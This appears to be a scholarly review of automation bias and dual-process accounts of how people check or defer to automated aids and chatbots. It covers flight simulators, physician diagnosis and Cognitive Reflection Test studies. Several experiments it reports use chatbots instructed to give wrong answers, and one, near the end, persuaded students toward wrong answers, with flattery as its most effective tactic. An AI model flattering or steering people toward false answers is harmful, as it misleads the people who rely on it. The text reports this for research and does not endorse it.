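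So a sensible reviewer would also check less under pressure, which is the first prediction of the dual-process account. Hurry can raise the cost of a check and also lower its value. If she has to rush, *d* might fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and the check would be worth only $3.

The two accounts differ more over which checks she drops. If something about a payment raises the chance of a software error to 10 percent, a check is worth $35, and she should make it despite the backlog. If only $50 is at stake on a routine case, a check is worth 70 cents, and she should skip it even on a quiet morning. Someone who only wanted to save effort would drop the most laborious checks, however much money was at stake.

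So skipping a check is sometimes not a mistake, even when the case turns out badly. Suppose the reviewer follows a good policy by skipping the $9 check, but by bad luck the payment was genuine and the bank's customer is left with a blocked card. An experimenter would record a commission error, and would also count it as overreliance because ten minutes' work would have exposed the error.

Jovchevski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analysing the concept of bias. They count a person as biased only if she had access to contrary evidence, and they do not count evidence as accessible if reaching it would take unreasonable effort. Errors that result from an unreasonable workload therefore fall outside automation bias. This is fair to the operator, but it creates a problem for research on workload, because the heaviest workloads would by definition produce no automation bias.

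They also accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, especially if it reliably outperforms people on something they cannot verify in a reasonable time. But a good average record is not always enough. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. The AI rates her high-risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few people with irregular incomes like hers, yet he defers because the system has generally done well. In terms of the formula, he has used the average *p* when he had good reason to think *p* was much higher for this applicant.

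The formula does not specify whose loss *L* is. The bank loses $500, but the reviewer may lose nothing if she followed the software, and her job if she overruled it and was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They relied on tools they trusted little, and explaining this does not require a mental shortcut either.

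Shared responsibility can affect the calculation in the same way. If the reviewer expects an auditor to catch half of the remaining errors before they do any harm, a check is worth $3.50 and isn't worth doing even if it costs only $4. Her reasoning is sound as long as the auditor does check. If the auditor is relying on her, both have misjudged *p* × *d* × *L* without being lazy.

The main difficulty for this account is that working out whether a check is worthwhile also takes effort, and the reviewer rarely learns *p* because she never hears about most of the errors she lets through. She probably relies on a habit that was roughly right when she formed it. If the software gets worse and *p* doubles to 0.04, a check is worth $14, and she should make it even during the backlog. If she keeps skipping checks after learning that *p* has doubled, the dual-process account fits her behavior better.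 She may also rely on habit at some times of the day and calculation at others.

### Is AI a third system?

The accounts so far treat the machine as something outside the person's thinking. Shaw and Nave propose counting it as a third cognitive system, System 3, which they define as external to the brain, automated, driven by data, and dynamic, meaning that it responds to the user and the situation. In their view, dual-process theories wrongly assume that all cognition takes place in a biological mind.

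The theory describes several routes from a question to an answer, including offloading and surrender. The fraud reviewer offloads if she asks a chatbot to add up last August's payments to the school outfitter and then compares the totals herself. She surrenders if she asks it whether the payment is fraud and adopts its answer. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, in which a person adopts the output without any thinking of her own, and mixed routes, such as verifying an answer before adopting it. They do not consider surrender necessarily irrational, since a statistically superior system may deserve deference.

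One objection is that automation bias already covers surrender. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission and commission, while surrender is a broader disposition to stop deliberating. But the older concept already included a claim about how people think. Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias partly as a replacement for vigilant information seeking, and Skitka's team explained it by people's tendency to act as cognitive misers. Shaw and Nave's main additions are the contrast with offloading and the idea that people may come to regard the machine's reasoning as their own.

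Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) object in *Before You Think* that surrender is ordinary deference, as when patients accept a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning or busy people accept a confident colleague's advice. They expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers as the chatbot would produce much the same results. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw has pointed to the difference that a human expert is an expert in only one domain. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues regard differences in scale, speed or availability as differences of degree that do not call for a new system.

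Klingbeil's results suggest that people sometimes treat human and machine advice differently, since the AI label influenced people and the expert label did not. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot in support of their own theory, but the study fits poorly with their prediction about the human adviser. It found that interaction with AI amplified people's biases more than interaction with other people did.

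They also argue that the idea of surrender undermines the idea of a third system, because nobody surrenders to a part of their own mind. This argument seems weaker because Shaw and Nave say plainly that System 3 is outside the self, so the objection is mostly to the word "system".

Their alternative, which Chiriatti introduced in 2021, is "System 0", AI that filters and arranges information before either kind of human thinking begins. Software that decides which payments reach the reviewer, and in what order, would be a simple case, though a full System 0 also adapts to its user and becomes part of how she habitually thinks. The theory predicts that the AI will keep influencing people after they stop using it. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which people who had worked with a biased diagnostic aid repeated its bias after the aid was gone. The finding is useful for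 understanding supervision, but ordinary learning could also explain it, since people who see many examples with the same mistaken label may learn the wrong rule.

### Does thinking come in two kinds?

In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul question whether two-system theories are coherent and whether the usual experiments support them. Other critics think a single system could explain the same data, or that the theories are too vague to test. Vagueness would be a serious problem in studying how people supervise automation, because if carelessly accepting a machine's output counts as System 1 and carefully accepting it counts as System 2 rationalization, the theory can fit almost anything a reviewer does.

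Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, criticize how dual-process theories group features. People often describe one type of process as intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other as the opposite on all four counts. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, but this typology allows only two.

The bat-and-ball problem is one of their counterexamples. The online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* summarises the argument. The answer "10 cents" is uncontrollable, in that no known experimental manipulation makes people think of 8 or 13 cents first. But it is also intentional, because it comes to mind only if a person means to solve the problem. Similarly, the thought "block it" may come unbidden to the reviewer at the fraud desk, but only because she has sat down to decide about payments.

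Evans and Stanovich had already answered much of this in 2013. They complained that critics attack a generic dual-process theory that nobody holds. They conceded that some of the criticisms apply to some theories, which is partly why they reduced the defining features to autonomy and the use of working memory. They answered the suggestion that thinking varies along a continuum by arguing that people do vary continuously in how carefully they deliberate, but that this variation is within Type 2 thinking. Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Valerie Thompson made a similar reply to Melnikoff and Bargh in a 2018 letter, *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, pointing out that dual-process theorists had explicitly rejected the view under attack.

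The reply answers the objection about the sixteen combinations, but the narrower theory makes fewer claims, and some critics think that it fails as well. *The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that defining the theory by autonomy and working memory does not solve its problems. The original criticism still applies to much applied writing on automation, which uses the older version of the theory, in which fast, unconscious and biased all go together.

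Bence Bago and De Neys raised a different challenge by asking people to answer a reasoning problem very quickly, while remembering a pattern, and then to answer it again in their own time. Most people who ended up right had already reached the logically correct answer by intuition, without needing System 2. On the usual default-interventionist account, they should mostly have started wrong and then corrected themselves.

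De Neys has revised the dual-process model so that System 1 may produce several intuitions of different strengths, some of them logically correct. When one is much stronger than the others, the person gives that answer without deliberating. When two are about equally strong, the person is uncertain, and starts to deliberate if the uncertainty passes a threshold. Deliberation stops once it has made one answer clearly stronger.

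In the outfitter example, suppose uncertainty is one minus the gap in strength between two intuitions, and the threshold is 0.7. The reviewer gets the intuition "block" from the software, and its strength is 0.8. If her hunch that a parent is buying uniforms has a strength of 0.2, her uncertainty is 0.4, and she blocks the payment at once. If the hunch has a strength of 0.7, her uncertainty is 0.9, and she opens the account history. Last August's payments raise the hunch to 1.0 and lower "block" to 0.5. Her uncertainty falls to 0.5, so she stops checking and releases the payment.

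This implies that a deadline should do little harm when the reviewer's strongest intuition is already right, but a lot when she needs to deliberate. It also implies that a supervisor can sometimes catch a machine's mistake without slowing down.

Robert Patterson argued in a 2017 article that intuition dominates human reasoning and decision-making, and that models of human-automation interaction should account for it. On this view, designers should make use of intuition instead of relying on people to override it. For example, the fraud desk's screen could show two years of a customer's payments as a simple chart, which would make a cluster of school purchases every August obvious at a glance and cut a ten-minute check to ten seconds.

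This is promising where experience teaches reliable patterns, as with the outfitter. It would help less with a new kind of fraud, or with the boat-parts supplier, about whom the reviewer has no useful intuitions. A misleading chart would also be as persuasive at a glance as an accurate one. Still, it suggests a remedy that should hold up better under time pressure than forcing people to stop and think.

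### Telling the accounts apart

Records of what people decided will not settle much of this, as a model by the economists Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, illustrates rather well. In their model, System 2 is in charge with probability α and picks the best option. The rest of the time System 1 chooses at random, favouring options with a greater weight *w*. The probability of choosing option *x* is

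(1 − α) × *w*(*x*) / (total weight of all the options) + α (if *x* is the best option)

If α is 0.6 and "block" and "release" have equal weight, a reviewer blocks with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8 when blocking is best.

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that α can have only one value for a given pattern of choices if the data include choices from sets of two and three options. But they also offer another interpretation of the same equation, in which α is the probability that a person follows a recommended ranking. As long as the software recommends the best option, a reviewer who thinks hard about 60 percent of her cases would produce the same records as one who copies the software in 60 percent of them, so the value of α doesn't show which kind of thinking produced the choices.

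Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014), in *Two of What?*, distinguish research on which inputs produce which outputs from research on the processes in between. Most studies of reliance are the first kind, but they can still separate the accounts to some extent if the experimenter changes the right input. If the loss from a missed error rises and checking takes the same effort, people should check more under the cost-benefit and motivated-tactician accounts, but about as often under the strict miser account. Letting people see the machine fail tests the trust account, though it also raises *p*, so the experimenter would need to measure trust separately. Removing a second task while keeping the same time per case tests the attentional account.

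For the second kind of research, experimenters need to record what happens before the decision, such as where people look and which pages they open. They can also ask a reviewer who opened the account history what it contained. If she remembers last August's payments but blocked the card anyway, she probably trusted the software more than the evidence or was afraid to overrule it. If she had the page open for a minute and remembers nothing, she probably wasn't paying attention. Neither method shows directly whether she was deliberating, and a surprise question works only once because she will expect it the next time.

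## Experiments on whether people check automated aids

Experimenters usually test whether people check an automated aid by giving them one that is right most of the time, planting a few errors in it and leaving accurate evidence within reach, so that anyone who follows a planted error could have caught it. The simplest experiments keep deadlines and side tasks the same for everyone, so they show how much people check without added pressure. Early experiments mostly counted wrong decisions. Some later ones also logged which readings people opened and how long they spent on each.

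### Flight simulators

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had crews handle a simulated engine shutdown using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent followed this advice even though the cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

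Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who read the steps from a checklist with crews who worked from memory. They concluded that people gather less information as a procedure becomes more automatic, whether the steps come from an electronic checklist or from memory. So a smooth routine may be part of the problem, even without a machine. This fits the dual-process view that people perform practised skills with little deliberate thought.

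Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an automated aid to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made better decisions with the aid than without it when it was right, but worse ones when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even when it conflicted with what they could feel in the aircraft's movement. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

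Experience does not reliably protect people from omission errors. In a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, experienced pilots made more of these errors than inexperienced ones, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more, but instructions that made pilots accountable had no significant effect. Some pilots also remembered seeing expected cues that had never appeared, so pilots' accounts of what they checked are not very reliable.

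Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simpler simulator in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka gives detailed figures in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. The 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

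Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design. Over the whole session, however, students with the aid did better than those without it.

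| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six. Part of the loss came from the experiment's design, because students without an aid could not follow a wrong directive. The events the aid did not announce therefore allow a fairer comparison.

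The students estimated that the aid gave the right directive 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, but they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. This counts against the view that people follow machines because they overestimate them. Beliefs still mattered somewhat, because students who thought the aid was often wrong made fewer commission errors. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more. (Skitka's text describes the first correlation the other way round, but the sign in her table is clear.)

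A second experiment, with 144 students, tested whether a partner would help. Students worked alone or in pairs, and in each pair the co-pilot helped monitor the display and also did multiplication problems. On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" beside each directive made a significant difference. A warning about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59, but not omission errors.

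In both experiments, students might have followed wrong directives because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked but gave the gauges too little weight. To find out which, Skitka gave another 200 students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor. Each question stated how reliable the two sources were. The students had no overall preference for the computer, and in the aircraft scenario they nearly always chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to check other information rather than discounting it.

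This result supports the cognitive miser explanation, because the bias disappeared when contrary evidence took no effort to find. It supports the attention explanation equally well, because students reading a sentence about a gauge had no joystick task to distract them. The result also doesn't hold everywhere, since the players in Klingbeil's experiment followed AI advice against evidence they had just judged for themselves.

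In the car and reactor scenarios, when one source recommended action and the other implied that nothing was wrong, students tended to side with the source that recommended action. In the simulator, the aid's directives called for action while the gauges usually implied that none was needed, so a preference for acting when in doubt may also explain some of the commission errors.

### Looking without seeing

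Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings people checked while supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Participants had to identify and repair faults while doing two small side tasks. Readings stayed hidden until someone clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare those with the ones people opened.

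The first experiment involved 56 engineering students, who had hours of training and had passed a test on the system. Fourteen of them diagnosed faults alone, and 42 had one of three versions of an aid. The researchers told the students with an aid to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students who worked alone, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

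While the aid was working properly, the students kept checking it, opening about 93 percent of the necessary readings. Over time they stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, which was arguably efficient. They also checked slightly less when checking took more effort, as dual-process theory predicts. They completed 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair were the most likely to skip this extra check.

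Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The time students spent on each reading helps explain why. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. In the terms Pennycook and his colleagues use, the students who missed the error had not detected the conflict, so nothing prompted them to deliberate.

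To test this interpretation, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had looked at and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six had not checked all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

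Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. They might have noticed the low reading, dismissed it, and then remembered what they expected, much as some pilots remembered cues that never appeared. The steady viewing times in the first experiment make this less likely. Also, 73 of the 77 students who caught the error could recall all the necessary readings, though they had more reason to remember them.

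Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to check it. A supervisor who saw only their click logs would have considered them diligent. These students apparently saved thought but not clicks, which fits the cognitive miser explanation if checking had become a habit that took little thought. Manzey and colleagues prefer to explain it as a withdrawal of attention, and their data rule out neither explanation.

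### One source at a time

Logs and questions can show what people looked at, but not how they combined that information. Researchers use Systems Factorial Technology to try to infer this from response times. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, applied it to a task in which people had to judge lengths quickly while an aid suggested answers that were usually, but not always, right.

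In this method, researchers make each source of information either easy or hard to use, which gives four combinations, and test whether the two difficulties slow people down separately or jointly. As *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* explains, they take the average time when both sources are hard, subtract the average for each case where only one is hard, and add the average when both are easy.

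For example, suppose reading the aid takes 0.5 seconds when its display is clear and 0.7 when it is faint, and judging the length takes 0.6 seconds when it is easy and 0.9 when it is hard. The table gives the average response times, in seconds, for three ways of using the two sources.

| | One source, chosen by a coin toss | Both at once, waiting for the slower | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aid, easy length | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
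| Faint aid, easy length | 0.65 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Clear aid, hard length | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Faint aid, hard length | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Result of the calculation | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

A result of zero rules out the middle column, but it does not distinguish people who use one source from people who use both in turn. To tell them apart, researchers repeat the calculation at every moment, using the share of trials still unanswered. At 1.2 seconds, someone who uses both sources in turn has answered only the trials on which both were easy, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. At 1.5 seconds, only the trials on which both were hard remain, so the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For someone who uses one source, the result is always zero, for instance 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 at 0.65 seconds. Real response times vary from trial to trial, which smooths the curve, but using one source still produces a flat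 line, and using both in turn still produces a dip followed by a rise.

Kneeland and Houpt found the pattern expected if people used a single source in every condition, including when they offered incentives for good performance and when people had seen the aid fail early in training. A further analysis suggested that people relied on the aid in some trials and on their own view of the length in others.

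The miser account would predict that people use one source, because this takes less effort than using two. But a strict miser should settle on the easier source rather than keep switching. Using one source may also be sensible in a task that rewards speed. The statistical evidence has a weakness too, because a flat line is taken to mean that there is no effect, but the experiment could have missed one.

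In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues studied a slower kind of judgment and reached a rather different conclusion. Each of their 24 participants decided 2,400 times whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, either alone or with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. In the model that fitted their decisions, advice inhibits the answer it contradicts, while people continue to gather their own evidence. People can therefore benefit from good advice and still sometimes overrule bad advice. In *Automated decision aids* (2023), a later study of the same task, people were more accurate with the aid than without it when the aid was right, and less accurate when it was wrong.

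The two models differ on whether people combine the aid with their own evidence in a single decision. Each may be correct for its own task, since an air traffic display probably gives people more time to take in both sources than a quick judgment of length does.

### Physicians and language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would notice when a chatbot's fluently argued diagnosis was wrong. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included training in critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional sources as they chose. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

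Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was presumably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

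The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show how far bad advice pulled physicians below their unaided level. A physician who ignored every recommendation would also have scored below the comparison group, because of missing the good advice. The scores also do not measure how much physicians deliberated. Physicians earned credit for evidence for and against each diagnosis as well as for the diagnosis itself, but one who carefully built a case for the wrong disease would lose marks, as would one who copied that diagnosis from ChatGPT.

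In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed this with a trial of 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all the physicians received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. According to the abstract, those who also saw ratings of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, so some of the lost marks were avoidable, at least when physicians had a hint about where to look.

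Wrong advice can mislead specialists too. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians a set of cases and let half of them use a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores. But the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources, so those with access could apparently have gained much more from it. Some may have rejected correct answers, but others may never have seen one because they asked the model poor questions, which would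 not be under-reliance.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments with simpler aids. Like Skitka's students, people in these experiments underestimated imperfect aids. In one, by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, the aid was always right 75 percent of the time, but different groups were told 60, 75 or 90 percent. The groups told 60 and 75 percent underestimated its accuracy, and only the group told 90 percent came close to the true figure. Other research in the review suggests that people disregard advice when they are more confident in themselves than in the machine, especially in familiar situations.

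Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes into circles and ellipses with a good aid, a poor one or none. Correct suggestions did not make the students' decisions more efficient. The researchers excluded four students as disengaged because they were wrong more than half the time when the good aid misled them on difficult shapes. Those four may have relied on the aid most, so the remaining data probably understate overreliance.

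Rejecting good advice can cause more errors than accepting bad advice. If an aid is right 94 times in 100, someone who accepts every recommendation makes six errors. Someone who catches all six but wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct recommendations makes about nine.

Like the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers, people who turn down good advice are hard to explain with a simple miser account, because accepting the advice would usually save effort. Following their own hunches may take as little effort, but then the account needs another factor, such as confidence or trust, to explain which easy answer they choose.

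Some people who distrust a machine also work harder. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half the students saw the aid fail at the beginning of the session. When it failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen the early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. Trust among those who had seen the early failure slowly recovered over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything, whereas a strict cognitive miser would have checked less as the aid proved reliable again.

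An early failure does not always help. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, including a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided or overrode it even though it outperformed human judgment. Manzey's students could click on the readings to check whether the aid was right, but a person who sees a forecast fail often cannot check the next one and can only decide whether to use it.

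## Experiments with chatbots and problems that invite a wrong intuition

Shaw and Nave used problems like the bat-and-ball problem to find out whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes when all the evidence is already in the question. People can check the chatbot's answer to that problem by adding up the two prices, without looking at a gauge as they would to check a cockpit aid.

Participants typed their answers to seven reworded Cognitive Reflection Test problems. Most could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside the problems as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation. On a problem like the bat and ball, for example, it might confidently give the wrong answer of 10 cents.

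The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no chatbot.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

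Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Some of this increase was justified, because the chatbot helped more than it hurt. If it was right on half of the problems, people with access got about 51 percent correct, about 5 percentage points more than those without it. But their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, and it was not reliably lower among people whose chatbot had been wrong more often.

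### Agreement or deference?

The 79.8 percent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people think of first, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents would have counted as following it. Shaw and Nave could have separated agreement from deference by asking people for an answer before they consulted the chatbot, but did not.

Comparison with the group that had no chatbot gives a rough estimate of how many extra errors the wrong answers caused. Having a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8 percent of those problems. If it made no difference to the problems on which they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy on the others by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So in every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer, people gave that answer about 80 times, but the net loss was only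 about 27 correct answers. They would probably have got most of the other 53 wrong anyway, often by making the same mistake.

The chatbot's correct answers are better evidence that it changed people's minds, because they contradict the tempting answer. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points on the problems where people consulted it. They did not necessarily accept the answer blindly. A short explanation of why 5 cents works is easy to follow, and it may have helped some people understand the problem.

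### Thirty seconds a problem

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem, and the rest had as long as they wanted. Everyone had the chatbot on all but one problem, which was placed at random. On that problem, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, hurried people consulted the chatbot on 49.9 percent of problems, compared with 53.9 percent for people with unlimited time, and followed its wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent. The researchers had expected hurried people to rely more on the chatbot. The results count against the prediction that people under pressure accept more wrong advice, but the test is weak because 30 seconds may not be enough to ask the chatbot a question, read the reply and type an answer.

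People under the time limit also followed fewer of the chatbot's correct answers (67.4 percent, compared with 80.3 percent without a limit). This is more likely because some of them ran out of time than because they became more suspicious. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as incorrect. If they also counted them as not following the chatbot, the results could hide an increase in deference under the limit. For example, if one in ten of the people who consulted a wrong chatbot ran out of time, the 72.3 percent who followed it would be about 80 percent of those who answered (72.3 ÷ 90), which is more than the 74.6 percent without a limit.

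Shaw and Nave also conclude that an accurate chatbot protects people from the effects of time pressure, but their pooled results do not show this. Across all participants, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both with no chatbot and with an accurate one available. The accurate chatbot raised accuracy with and without the limit. When the chatbot was right, the limit did lower accuracy less among people who used it at least twice (from 80.0 to 71.3 percent) than among people who hardly used it (from 51.5 to 34.0 percent). But participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

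### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, while participants with neither pay nor feedback rejected 20.0 percent. The group with pay and feedback also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent, so they were more selective, not just more distrustful.

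The result fits a motivated tactician better than a strict cognitive miser. It also fits the trust account, because feedback showed people that the chatbot could be wrong, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of pay.

The higher rejection rate does not mean that wrong advice did less harm. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy on the one problem people solved without the chatbot, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. With a chatbot available that gave wrong answers, accuracy rose from 30.7 to 45.5 percent, so the gap grew from about 12 points to about 19, though estimates based on one problem per person are imprecise. Some people may have rejected the wrong answers because they were now solving the problems themselves, not because they were examining the chatbot's reasoning more critically.

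### What counts as surrender

Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave examined how people answered after consulting a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. In 73.2 percent of cases, people gave the chatbot's answer, which the researchers classed as cognitive surrender. In 19.7 percent, they rejected it and answered correctly, which the researchers classed as cognitive offloading. In the other 7.1 percent, they rejected it but still got the problem wrong.

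These labels describe how people think, but the researchers inferred them from answers alone. Someone who spent a minute working through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered. Someone who already knew the problem and typed "5" without reading the reply would count as having offloaded, even though she had not relied on the chatbot.

The labels also help to explain an apparent contradiction. The pooled analysis found that time pressure made surrender more likely, although people in the second experiment had not followed wrong answers more often under the limit. That analysis compares surrender only with correct rejections (offloading). Under time pressure, these fell from about 18 to 6 percent of cases, while failed rejections rose from about 6 to 14 percent and surrender rose only from about 76 to 80 percent. The odds of surrender over offloading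 therefore roughly tripled (from 76 ÷ 18 to 80 ÷ 6), mainly because hurried people who rejected the chatbot's answer were less able to find the right one.

In a critique written with the help of an AI model, the editor Jim Shimabukuro objects that the theory does not specify what causes surrender. A fluent answer might seem true because it is easy to read, or people might defer to the chatbot as an authority, and each cause would need a different remedy. He also doubts that trick arithmetic problems resemble most questions people ask chatbots, which often have no single correct answer. The problems do resemble a supervisor's job in that the person can check the recommendation. But a chatbot that gets half of them wrong is unusually unreliable, and people may check a more reliable one less.

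### Who follows wrong answers

Dual-process theory predicts that reflective people will follow fewer wrong answers. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less and did better on the problems it got wrong, but those who consulted it were not reliably less likely to follow it. The second experiment also found no reliable link between need for cognition and following the chatbot, and the time limit did not detectably change this. Shaw and Nave found the predicted link only when they pooled all the data. People with a higher need for cognition may therefore be protected mainly by being less inclined to ask the chatbot for an answer.

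In the pooled data, people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers. This could be because they reflect more, or because they find the problems easier.

Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor. People with more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more in each of the first two experiments and were more likely to follow it. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the problems, so someone who had just relied on the chatbot six times may have reported more trust as a result.

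### When people answer first

No direct replication by another team has appeared, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their design separates deferring to a chatbot from already agreeing with it. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. After each discussion, they could change their answer.

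One experiment, a severe test with 420 students, ended with the question that each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. Some students discussed it with a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer, and 42 percent of them switched to that answer. Of those who saw only a one-line message stating that the wrong answer was correct, 17 percent switched. The researchers estimate the chance of switching at random as half of a person's remaining doubt, or 2.5 percent for someone who is 95 percent sure. Because every student had first answered correctly, none of those who switched had already agreed with the chatbot.

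The discussion was far more persuasive than the one-line message, which is hard to explain if students were acting as cognitive misers, because accepting a bare answer takes less effort than reading and replying to an argument. At least some students presumably thought about what the chatbot wrote and were convinced by it. Their thinking may still have been shallow, since flattery was the chatbot's most successful tactic and students with a high need for cognition resisted it best.

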